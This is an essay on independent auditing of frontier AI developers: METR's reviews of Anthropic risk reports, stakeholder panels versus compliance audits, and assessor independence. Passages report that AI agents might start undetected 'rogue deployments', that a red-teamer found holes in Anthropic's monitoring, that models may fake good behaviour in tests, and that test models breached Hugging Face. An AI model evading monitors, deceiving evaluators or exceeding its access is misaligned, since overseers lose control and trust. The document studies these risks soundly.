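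Anthropic wrote a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed two versions of it, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. In the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them.

The third case is Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR saw additional non-public material and again wrote two reviews. In the second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported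 its conclusion. METR was criticising the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. The review shows that an assessor that relies on a company for access can still publicly reject the company's reasoning on an important question.

METR (2026) advises readers to use the original of these two reviews because it covers the report as METR first received it. This precaution is useful because if a company can correct its report after seeing the criticism, and only the final review is published, readers won't know how good the company's reasoning was before somebody checked it.

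METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. All of these reviews are what the Frontier Model Forum calls holistic reviews, because Anthropic wrote the argument and METR examined it. None is a full compliance review, since METR could have found every argument in a report convincing without checking whether the right committee had met before a launch.

### The Frontier Risk Report

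METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This time METR built the argument itself. It asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR also drew on its own tests, published sources, and the results of an exercise in which, by its account, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

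METR organised the evidence under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try to do it) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to detect and shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

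The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some of its earlier arrangements, but they let the companies decide which of their non-public information METR could publish. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved its information, so readers can't tell whether others took part and withdrew. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships.

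METR states most of these limits itself and stands by its conclusions. This openness makes the report more credible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about which omissions mattered. The report is also more useful for its general conclusion than as a guide to any one company. It does not rank companies, so a customer cannot use it to check whether Google monitors its agents better than Meta does.

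On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the three reviews published by May most resemble AAL-1, because METR examined a limited set of claims over a limited time. Its access to unredacted arguments is closer to AAL-2. The Frontier Risk Report seems best described as a broad AAL-1 assessment with some features of AAL-2. Like an AAL-2 audit, it covers companies' internal use of AI and not just one product, and METR had access to unreleased models. But the assessment covered only four weeks, and the companies supplied much of the information about their own practices, whereas AAL-2 auditors would rely mainly on direct evidence, such as decision records and interviews across several departments.

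### Safety culture

A company's safety culture is how its people treat safety in practice, including whether they report bad news and what happens to them when they do. No third party appears to have published an assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. METR's list of its work up to 5 November 2026 includes none, although a company could have commissioned one privately. Among the scorecards, the closest is the Future of Life Institute's grading of whistleblowing policies, which mostly shows what companies have written down.

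Limited access partly explains the gap. Homewood and colleagues point out that a reviewer can learn little about what it is like to work somewhere from organisation charts and board minutes, and not much more from process documents. The reviewer would need to interview staff in private, sit in on meetings and have casual conversations, all of which belong to the operational tier. Brundage and colleagues include a safety-culture assessment across departments only at AAL-3, though they expect interviews at lower levels to reveal some signs of trouble.

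Waiting for AAL-3 may be a mistake, because a reviewer could already ask 40 engineers, chosen at random and promised anonymity, whether they had ever kept quiet about a safety problem and why. If 15 of them said they had, the board would have good reason to doubt the reports it receives, however well the company complied with its written procedures. The answers wouldn't prove that the company was safe, and some engineers would still hold back.

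### Full compliance with a weak framework

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still be reckless, because it decides what to promise. Suppose two companies are training models that could help someone attack a power grid, and neither has adequate safeguards. The first promised to stop training in that situation but continues anyway. The second promised only to "consider further measures", so it discusses some and continues training. The first company would fail a compliance review and the second would pass, although the danger is the same. Publishing compliance results could therefore give companies a reason to promise less.

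Developers can also change their promises. Many people believed that earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, weakened that promise. A lead author of the new version defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

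The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's new policy contains no hard commitments. Anthropic now publishes a separate roadmap for work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but describes its contents as public goals, not commitments. A reviewer can check whether a company met a goal, but can't easily say the company broke a rule if it missed the goal.

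In return, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months and obtain external review in some cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) admits to having been too sceptical about these reports. The August edition ran to 186 pages and contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. This helps anyone trying to judge the company, provided it did not leave out the worst information. But disclosure doesn't replace a promise to stop, because a company could explain in detail why it was going ahead with something dangerous.

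Even when a threshold looks clear, someone has to decide whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026, after METR had studied Anthropic's internal data, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If only the company's reading counts, a compliance reviewer can do little more than confirm that the company followed its own interpretation of the policy.

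Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework would control the risks even if the company followed it perfectly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both and to apply outside standards as well, so that a company could not pass simply by deleting a promise from its framework.

This reply is right, but it depends on the quality of the outside standards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing frontier models' capabilities. Industry best practice is also a fairly weak standard, since the best existing provisions combined would score only 51 per cent on SaferAI's scale. Auditors who want stricter standards would have to borrow from older industries, such as nuclear power, and defend their choices to a developer that may think the comparison unfair.

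For a year after a company rewrites its safety framework, reviewers could check the company against both the old and new versions and publish the results side by side. They could do this without waiting for better standards. A company that passed only under the new version would then have to explain why it changed the rule.

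## The two methods compared on the same questions

A company that promised very little can pass a compliance review. Stakeholder scoring has the opposite weakness, because the people a company affects can see that a promise is weak but usually can't see whether the company kept it. Comparing the two methods on the same questions makes these weaknesses easier to weigh.

Public evidence about real companies is limited, so parts of the comparison use Larkfield, an invented developer. Larkfield's safety framework states that a committee of three directors receives the safety results a week before any release and can block it, and that the company "consults external stakeholders" about how much risk to accept. Its stakeholder panel has ten users, ten employees and ten people who don't use its products but could be harmed by their misuse. Its auditor reads decision records and interviews staff,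 which is roughly AAL-2 access.

### Can anyone other than the chief executive stop a release?

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). The computer scientist Zico Kolter leads the four-person committee, which is part of the board and separate from the internal Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that directors would consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can also halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which is otherwise critical of the new structure. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*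 (2025), OpenAI gives Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, which would make it harder to weaken these powers quietly.

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain but doesn't identify who made the decision. If the chief executive made it, the episode isn't evidence that anyone else could have. Better evidence would be a release that the chief executive wanted and someone else stopped.

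Larkfield's panel would start with the published framework and press coverage. On a scale from 0 to 4, users might give the company 3 for a clear rule. Employees might give it 1 if several of them had heard a director complain about learning of a launch from the news. The panel could fairly conclude that Larkfield has promised a check on its chief executive and that some staff doubt it works, but it couldn't establish what happened before any particular launch. It could easily mistake a well-worded rule for an effective one, or judge the whole company by one vivid story from one department.

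Suppose the auditor finds that the committee reviewed six releases in two years and blocked none. The committee got the results a week before launch for four of them, but only the night before for the other two. Its charter also lets the chief executive replace its members at any time. The auditor could conclude that the committee has a veto, but that the chief executive can prevent its use by replacing members.

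An auditor who graded the framework as written might report the two late deliveries but leave out the power of dismissal, since no promise covers it. The six approvals could mean that the committee approves whatever it receives, or that staff hold back doubtful models because they expect it to object. The auditor should therefore ask engineers about releases that never reached the committee.

### Do the people exposed to the risk have any say in how much is accepted?

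Panel members have first-hand evidence on this question because they know whether anyone asked them. Most were probably not asked. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), survey participants named typical end-users (58 per cent) and domain experts (23 per cent) as the outside groups that developers engaged most. These groups need not include, for example, a person who loses her savings to a fraud that someone else's chatbot made easier. Even when developers involved outsiders early, they mostly held a few consultations with small samples.

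OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example because the outcome was cautious. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The CBS News account doesn't mention any outside group taking part. The people exposed to the risk may well have benefited, but they would have had no more say if OpenAI had gone ahead.

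Suppose Larkfield asked 200 members of the public in March how much risk of misuse they would tolerate. Panel members who took part remember a serious discussion and score the company well. The auditor then finds an email in the company's files showing that executives had already set the threshold in February. The panel has no access to those files and would not have found the email.

The auditor might still record that Larkfield kept its promise, because the framework promised to consult people but didn't promise to do so before deciding. On the Democracy Levels scale, the exercise would barely reach Level 1. The auditor can establish the order of events, but needs an outside standard to call it unacceptable. The panel can call it unacceptable on its own authority and explain what its members would want instead. But because panel members help to score the company, they have some influence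 over it, and may wrongly assume that the rest of the public does too.

### What each method can judge

| | Stakeholder scoring | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the criteria | Democratic principles, turned into questions by researchers or the panel | The developer's safety framework, sometimes with outside standards |
| Who scores | People the company affects | An expert third party |
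| Evidence | Published documents, press reports, personal experience | Internal records, interviews, system logs |
| Need for consent | None for public evidence | Needed for most evidence unless a law compels access |
| Form of the result | A judgement of how acceptable each arrangement is | A finding on each promise, with a level of assurance |
| Handling of disagreement | Publish each group's scores separately | The company may correct facts, and the auditor decides the conclusion |
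| Typical error | Trusting good wording, or generalising from one scandal | Passing a company that keeps weak promises |

The main difference is that a panel can reject the standard itself but has to take much of the company's conduct on trust, whereas a compliance auditor can check the conduct but has to accept most of the standard. Stelling and colleagues noticed the auditor's limitation when they scored G42's framework. They gave its internal audits only 25 per cent, partly because audits that "verify compliance with our policy" may never test whether the company identified the right risks. Oddly, they gave 90 per cent for its annual external audits, which G42 also describes as checks of compliance.

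Auditors could write their own criteria, and Brundage and colleagues want them to be able to do so instead of only validating approaches the company has chosen. This works for technical matters, such as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, but less well for deciding how much risk is acceptable. An auditor who decides that a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year is tolerable, and one in 1,000 is not, has made that choice for millions of people who never appointed an auditor to make it. Similarly, a panel could demand internal records, but it would need someone with the time and training to find and interpret them.

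The two methods also produce different kinds of disagreement. If two auditors disagree about whether the committee saw the results before a launch, one of them is wrong, and further records may show which. Users and non-users can disagree about whether consulting 200 people was enough even when both groups understand the facts.

### A combined audit

Some expert assessments already involve stakeholders. In the assurance process that Kim and colleagues designed, the assessor interviews everyone from an organisation's leaders to the communities an AI system affects, and then compares the system with a table of best practices. Affected people provide evidence, but the assessor still makes the judgement. Kim and colleagues tried the process on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance.

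A fuller combination would let them judge as well:

1. A body other than the developer chooses the panel, which settles the questions and their weights before anyone gathers evidence.
2. The auditor works out how to check each question and warns the panel about any that no record could answer.
3. The auditor goes inside the company and writes a factual finding on each question, noting what the company withheld.
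4. The auditor scores how well the company kept its own rules. The panel scores how acceptable the arrangement is, using the same findings and without seeing the auditor's scores.
5. The auditor publishes both sets of scores with the weights and as much of the findings as confidentiality allows.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends involving experts before the scope, test plan and acceptance criteria are set. The same reasoning applies to a panel, because people who join after someone else has defined an acceptable result can do little more than comment on it.

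Larkfield's results might look like this, on the scale from 0 to 4:

| Question | Panel's weight | Auditor's score | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone else stop a release? | 40% | 3 | 2 |
| Do exposed people have a say? | 60% | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The auditor gives Larkfield a 4 on the second question because Larkfield held the consultation it had promised. The panel gives it a 1 because they consider the promise itself worth very little. Both scored the same findings, so the gap mostly reflects a disagreement about standards, which an average of the two scores (2.5) would hide.

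Publishing both scores also gives developers less incentive to make weaker promises, because a weaker promise might raise the auditor's score but would probably lower the panel's.

### Precedents in sustainability and human rights

Companies have used stakeholder panels since the 1990s to comment on their social and environmental reports. *Critical Friends* (Forstater, Dupré and colleagues, 2007) describes how The Body Shop, Ben & Jerry's and others set up early panels, and how accounting firms and consultancies then took over much of the work because they seemed more rigorous. Companies later returned to panels because an accurate report can still leave out what readers care about. This history suggests that neither professional firms nor stakeholder panels were sufficient alone, though Forstater, Dupré and their colleagues worked for two organisations that convene such panels.

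At Lafarge, a French building-materials company, the panel had ten members, including a trade unionist, a works council representative, an ethical investor and Alastair McIntosh, an activist who had led the campaign against the company's main quarry project. Each November they met top executives, usually including the chief executive, to discuss selected problems. In spring they met the sustainability team and worked on a critical opinion of the draft report, which Lafarge published in the report itself. The panel didn't formally verify the report's data, and Forstater and colleagues found no panel that had investigated a company's performance in detail or audited its data. BSR, a business network for sustainability, notes that panels on reporting tend to want a say in policy too, and advises companies to define the scope clearly. For an AI developer, that tendency might be a reason to give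 the panel a wider scope from the start.

BP gave a panel much more access. In 2001 its chief executive asked for independent scrutiny of the Tangguh gas project in Papua, Indonesia. The four members, chaired by the American politician George Mitchell, had their own secretariat and a separate fund for visits and research. They met villagers and officials, could request any information, and checked the project against BP's own policies. They published unedited annual reviews, and BP had to explain publicly how it would carry out each recommendation or why it couldn't. The panel comes closer to a combined audit, except that its members were eminent experts appointed by the chief executive. Forstater and colleagues learned how it worked largely from BP and the panel's secretariat.

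The closest precedent is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, which brings together technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics to protect free expression and privacy against government demands. An outside assessor examines each member company every two or three years. The *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes how the work is divided.

The assessor first reviews the company's policies and procedures, including the board's role and the rules for escalating a problem, and then examines about eight real cases, such as a government's demand for a user's data. Members from outside the companies suggest cases, and the company and the assessor agree on the final list. The assessor's report must name any suggested case they left out and explain why. The assessor must also state whether the company gave enough access. The assessor supplies evidence and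 recommendations, but GNI's members decide the outcome. A committee of members questions the company and the assessor and makes a preliminary judgement, and GNI's board then decides whether the company is trying in good faith to follow GNI's principles and getting better at it.

An AI audit could use the rule on cases almost unchanged. Outside members could nominate the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, or the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI could avoid a nominated case only if the auditor recorded the omission. But the six governance questions in GNI's toolkit would need additions, because none directly covers who can stop a product.

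The verdicts themselves are less encouraging, because a reader can't use them to tell a company that barely passed from one that did very well. Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that all five companies in the 2015/16 cycle were compliant. The verdicts from the fourth cycle, in 2021/22, are just as favourable. Global Network Initiative's *2021/2022 Company Assessments* lists 11 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and its *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* reports that the board found good-faith efforts by the companies it assessed. Good faith with some improvement is a mild standard, though perhaps all the companies deserved to pass, since those that volunteer for such scrutiny may be better than most. GNI's board also attached recommendations, but published scores on each question would give outsiders more information.

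### Confidentiality, expertise and capture

A combined audit would not require the 30 panel members to read a developer's internal papers, though developers would probably raise that objection first. The panel can judge a veto without seeing model weights or instructions for an attack, and the auditor can summarise most governance records. The harder problem is who controls the summary. At GNI, the assessor may include non-public information in its report only with the company's permission, and committee members may not press the assessor for more. A company could therefore keep the February email out of the report, which would make the March consultation look sincere. Under the combined design, if the company withheld something that mattered to a question, the auditor should mark that question "not shown" and neither the auditor nor the panel should score it. This rule depends on the auditor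 knowing that the email exists.

The panel's lack of expertise is a weaker objection, because the panel doesn't have to estimate how dangerous a model is. But members do have to understand the findings, and they could choose poor weights if they react to a recent scandal. The auditor and outside specialists could challenge the draft weights before the panel settles them. Forstater and colleagues recommend briefings, site visits and formal training for panel members. These help, but a member who has spent three years learning how a company works is no longer a typical member of the public, so the panel needs to replace its members regularly.

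Capture is a more serious objection, partly because it rarely looks like bribery. Forstater and colleagues found that companies generally choose the panel members, sometimes with help from a chair or facilitator. The researchers also praise panels for turning "distrustful opponents into critical friends", which a sceptic could read as describing capture. Members who meet the same executives twice a year may come to like them, or may not want to lose their seats.

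Lafarge's panel published a yearly statement of its members' interests, and McIntosh put his correspondence and discussion notes online. Both practices take little effort and are worth copying. An AI developer's panel would need stronger protection, such as selection by lot and fixed terms that the company cannot cut short. Selection by lot would also make it harder for a well-organised campaign group to fill the panel with its supporters. Members who disagree with the majority should be able to publish their own scores, so that an executive who won over most of the panel would still have to answer the rest.

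## What independence consists of

An assessor can lose its independence through capture, but also by needing next year's contract or the company's permission to publish. Because an assessor can be independent in some respects but not others, it helps to split independence into six parts and ask a question about each.

| Part | Test question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Would the assessor lose income if the company disliked the findings? | One developer supplies half its revenue |
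| Selection | Who chose the assessor, and who can replace it? | The company approached three firms and hired the mildest |
| Personal ties | Does anyone on the team own shares in the company, or have a past or likely future job there? | The lead assessor still holds shares |
| Method | Who decided what to test and what counts as a pass? | The company supplied the tests and the pass marks |
| Access | Can the assessor get evidence that the company would rather keep back? | It sees only documents the company picked |
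| Publication | Can the assessor publish an unwelcome conclusion without permission? | The company approves the text |

Access is part of independence because a company that controls the evidence can lead an assessor to the wrong conclusion, even if the assessor is honest and thinks freely.

### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

The accounting profession's ethics codes distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind if she reaches her judgement without giving way to pressure or self-interest. She has independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would have no reason to doubt her. An auditor who owns shares in a client may judge its accounts honestly and still lack independence in appearance. Another may have no ties to the client but lack independence of mind because she goes easy on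 a finance director she admires.

Outsiders can't observe an auditor's state of mind, so rules about auditors' fees, shareholdings and employment mostly regulate whether they appear independent. Some auditors who pass these rules are still too timid to criticize a developer, and some who are excluded would have been honest.

An assessor's published work gives some evidence about its independence of mind. METR, for example, rejected the argument in part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought a survey on how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An assessor anxious to please would probably have asked only for clearer wording. The review doesn't show that METR would be equally blunt if its findings threatened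 a launch.

### Who pays

The least controversial rule is a ban on pay that depends on results. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, follows this rule, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also accepts payment for evaluation contracts but refuses grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates, and it keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation off that evaluation. The ban on results-based pay is easy to keep but limited, because even when the fee is flat, the findings may affect whether the client hires the assessor again. The same pressure exists in other industries where the audited firm pays.

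Apollo generally asks its clients to pay the market rate because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry, while METR takes no money from AI companies. Fees let assessors expand as demand for their work grows, without first having to persuade a foundation to fund them. But when donations fund an assessor instead, the AI company has no fees to withhold. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Such a company can raise money from investors, who may want its revenue to grow, which makes its dependence on clients more important.

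METR can raise money without the companies. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a looser policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, which allowed such gifts if they made up less than half of METR's funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. The stricter rule, which is clearly better, is presumably the later one.

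The companies still give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers bill for the use of a model. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating their models. A company that can't cut METR's pay could therefore still make its research slower or more expensive by withdrawing free access. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably afford to pay the list price for released models and accept free access only to unreleased ones, which it can't buy.

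AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, takes donations from employees of AI companies. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage describes these employees as insiders who would like to see more accountability. That is plausible, though some may also own shares in their employers. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI and may gain if audits become common. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI companies or their customers. These funders could more easily lead AVERI to exaggerate the need for audits than to excuse a particular developer. AVERI could reassure readers by publishing how much of its income comes from each company's employees.

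A government institute gets its budget from taxpayers, so ministers can cut its funding but developers can't. Ministers may not welcome a harsh report on a company they hope will invest in the country. The institute also needs the developer's permission to inspect the company unless the law lets it demand access. Britain's AI Security Institute helps to fund METR, so agreement between the two isn't fully independent evidence.

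### Limits on income from one client

Accounting rules also limit the share of a firm's total fees that can come from a single client, usually to 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the country and the type of client. A firm that exceeds the limit must add safeguards or eventually give up the audit.

AI assessors would struggle to meet these limits because there are so few developers. A firm whose clients all pay the same fee needs at least seven clients to keep each one's share under 15 per cent, and at least ten to keep it to 10 per cent. Suppose each of the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025 hired one assessor and paid a similar fee. They could support only one specialist firm under either limit, since two firms would need at least 14 clients under the 15 per cent limit. A strict cap could therefore give that firm a monopoly, leaving developers with no other specialist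 to hire if its work was poor.

Measures to protect trade secrets could make assessors more dependent on their clients. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies and assessors have discussed a rule, meant to protect these secrets, that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule covered whole organisations and not just individuals, it would tie each assessor to one client. Anthropic's arrangement with METR avoids this by separating people within METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

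Large commercial firms could easily meet a cap on the share of income that comes from one developer. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator, and one developer's fees would be a tiny share of Accenture's income. But they might matter a great deal to the manager who runs the project and wants it renewed. A cap should therefore apply to the unit that does the work as well as to the parent company. Otherwise it would favour large general firms over specialists without making assessors' judgement more independent.

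For now, disclosure seems more realistic than a cap. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial relationships, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Readers who knew that 60 per cent of an assessor's income came from one developer could treat a favourable report on that developer with more caution.

### Who selects the assessor and sets the method

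Developers choose the outsiders who examine them. For example, after two security incidents in 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Anthropic chose the reviewer itself, though METR may well have been the best choice.

A company's choice of assessor can bias the published results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each of three assessors independently has a 30 per cent chance of passing a doubtful safety process. A company that hires one at random passes 30 per cent of the time. If it can sound out all three and hire whichever seems most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

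Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company couldn't shop for an assessor with easier conditions. Assessors have begun to write common standards themselves. METR contributed to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, according to METR's *Careers* page. A shared standard helps an assessor refuse bad terms if its competitors will refuse them too. But the people who write these rules may have to work under them, so it is worth checking whether the rules are strict enough to inconvenience them. The same applies to Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and of Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Even with common terms, a company could still choose the assessor it expects to be most lenient.

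An assessor's control over method can vary from one job to the next, even when its funding is the same, as METR's was for the Frontier Risk Report and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR had more control in the Frontier Risk Report, where it built its own argument, than in the reviews, where Anthropic had already decided which evidence and steps mattered.

### Anthropic's criteria of October 2026

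On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices as embedded evaluators, and set out four conditions for outsiders who assess frontier models. Assessors need enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is faking good behaviour. They must be independent, meaning they own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. They must be able to learn how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work, and they must be free to publish.

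These are good conditions, but greater access tends to reduce operational independence. The METR team works on Anthropic's computers, in its offices and with its internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). If Anthropic took these away, the work would stop. An embedded evaluator can hardly avoid this dependence, so it would be more accurate to promise that the company won't withdraw access because of a finding.

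The team also normally has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they matter enough. Most questions about governance can be answered without knowing a model's architecture. The restriction on privileged information could matter more, since a lawyer's memo might show what executives knew about a danger before a release.

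Another of Anthropic's partners falls short of the company's own fourth condition. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review. A company can reasonably want to see how a newcomer handles secrets, but an assessor hoping for more access has a reason to be agreeable in its first report. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by basing its decision on how well the assessor protects secrets and how good its work is, and by letting someone else judge the work.

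None of the four conditions covers who chooses the assessor. Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank can't choose its examiners.

The table shows where each kind of assessor seems weakest, apart from selection, which is a problem for most of them.

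| Assessor | Money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus free use of models | Access, which each developer decides |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | Money, if few clients supply most of it |
| Accenture's Faculty | Commercial income | Other business the parent might want from the developer |
| SecureBio | A non-profit | Publication, which Anthropic must approve |
| AVERI | Donations, some from AI company employees | Donors' ties to the companies |
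| A government institute | Taxes | Political pressure, and access if it has no legal powers |
| Raters who use public documents | Varies | Access, since they have almost none |

Someone who thinks money is the main source of bias would trust METR over Apollo, while someone more worried about hidden records might prefer a paid auditor with full access to an unpaid one who sees only what the company selects. A single grade for independence would hide how these concerns were weighed, so an audit report should answer each of the six questions separately.

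### Hard cases

**A former employee leads the audit.** Suppose Larkfield's auditor worked there until last year. She knows which records exist and whom to ask, but she may still own shares, have friends on the safety team or have helped to write the rules she is now checking. Accounting codes bar members of an audit team from owning shares in the client. Cooling-off rules also apply to people who move between an audit firm and its client. In the United States, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

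Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, because the hope of a future job can influence an assessor as much as loyalty to a past employer. A long ban would make hiring harder in such a small field. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR advertises base salaries that compete with those of the top developers, which should make its staff less keen to leave, although a developer can also offer shares.

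Larkfield's former employee should sell her shares and avoid assessing any decision she took part in. She could advise the team at once, but someone else should lead it for the first year or two. She should also promise not to return to Larkfield for a similar period. These rules also help with resentment, since someone who left on bad terms may judge the company too harshly.

**A donor owns shares in the audited company.** In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the allegation but does not verify it. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, says it did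 not receive the shares. METR's incomplete public list of donors includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the other foundation in the allegation.

Whatever the facts, the donated stake may be large enough to affect independence. According to Protos, Forbes put it at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. At that upper limit, the stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. If a damning audit cut the company's value by 1 per cent, the owner would lose about $77 million, more than all the commitments METR announced in August. Even a foundation that gave every dollar to charity would then have less to give.

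A donor's financial stake in the audited company affects the audit only if the donor can reward or punish the assessor. A foundation that has already paid a five-year grant has less influence than one that decides each year whether to renew. The assessor should publish the size of the gift and what it knows of the donor's holdings, and keep the donor away from drafts and staffing. It would also make sense to apply the 15 per cent limit to the combined gifts of all donors with large stakes in the audited company. METR could meet such a limit more easily than Apollo could meet a limit on fees, because there are many more possible donors than developers.

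**The assessor also sells services to the developer.** A consultancy that audits a developer might hope to win other work from it, or might help its own clients install the developer's models. A harsh audit would then put that business at risk as well as the audit fee. The simplest rule bars the assessor from selling the developer anything else during the audit and for a year afterwards, and requires it to disclose any business that depends on the developer's products.

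Giving advice can compromise an assessor's independence even when nobody pays for it. METR helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks, and many developers have adopted policies based on it. Its staff also found flaws in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Finding flaws is ordinary assessment work, but if METR proposed a repair and later judged whether the repaired system was adequate, it would partly be assessing its own work. A different team should do that check, for the same reason that accountants who design a client's financial controls should not audit them.

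**The assessor shares the developers' social circle.** METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its funders have links to effective altruism, a movement influential among people who work on AI safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

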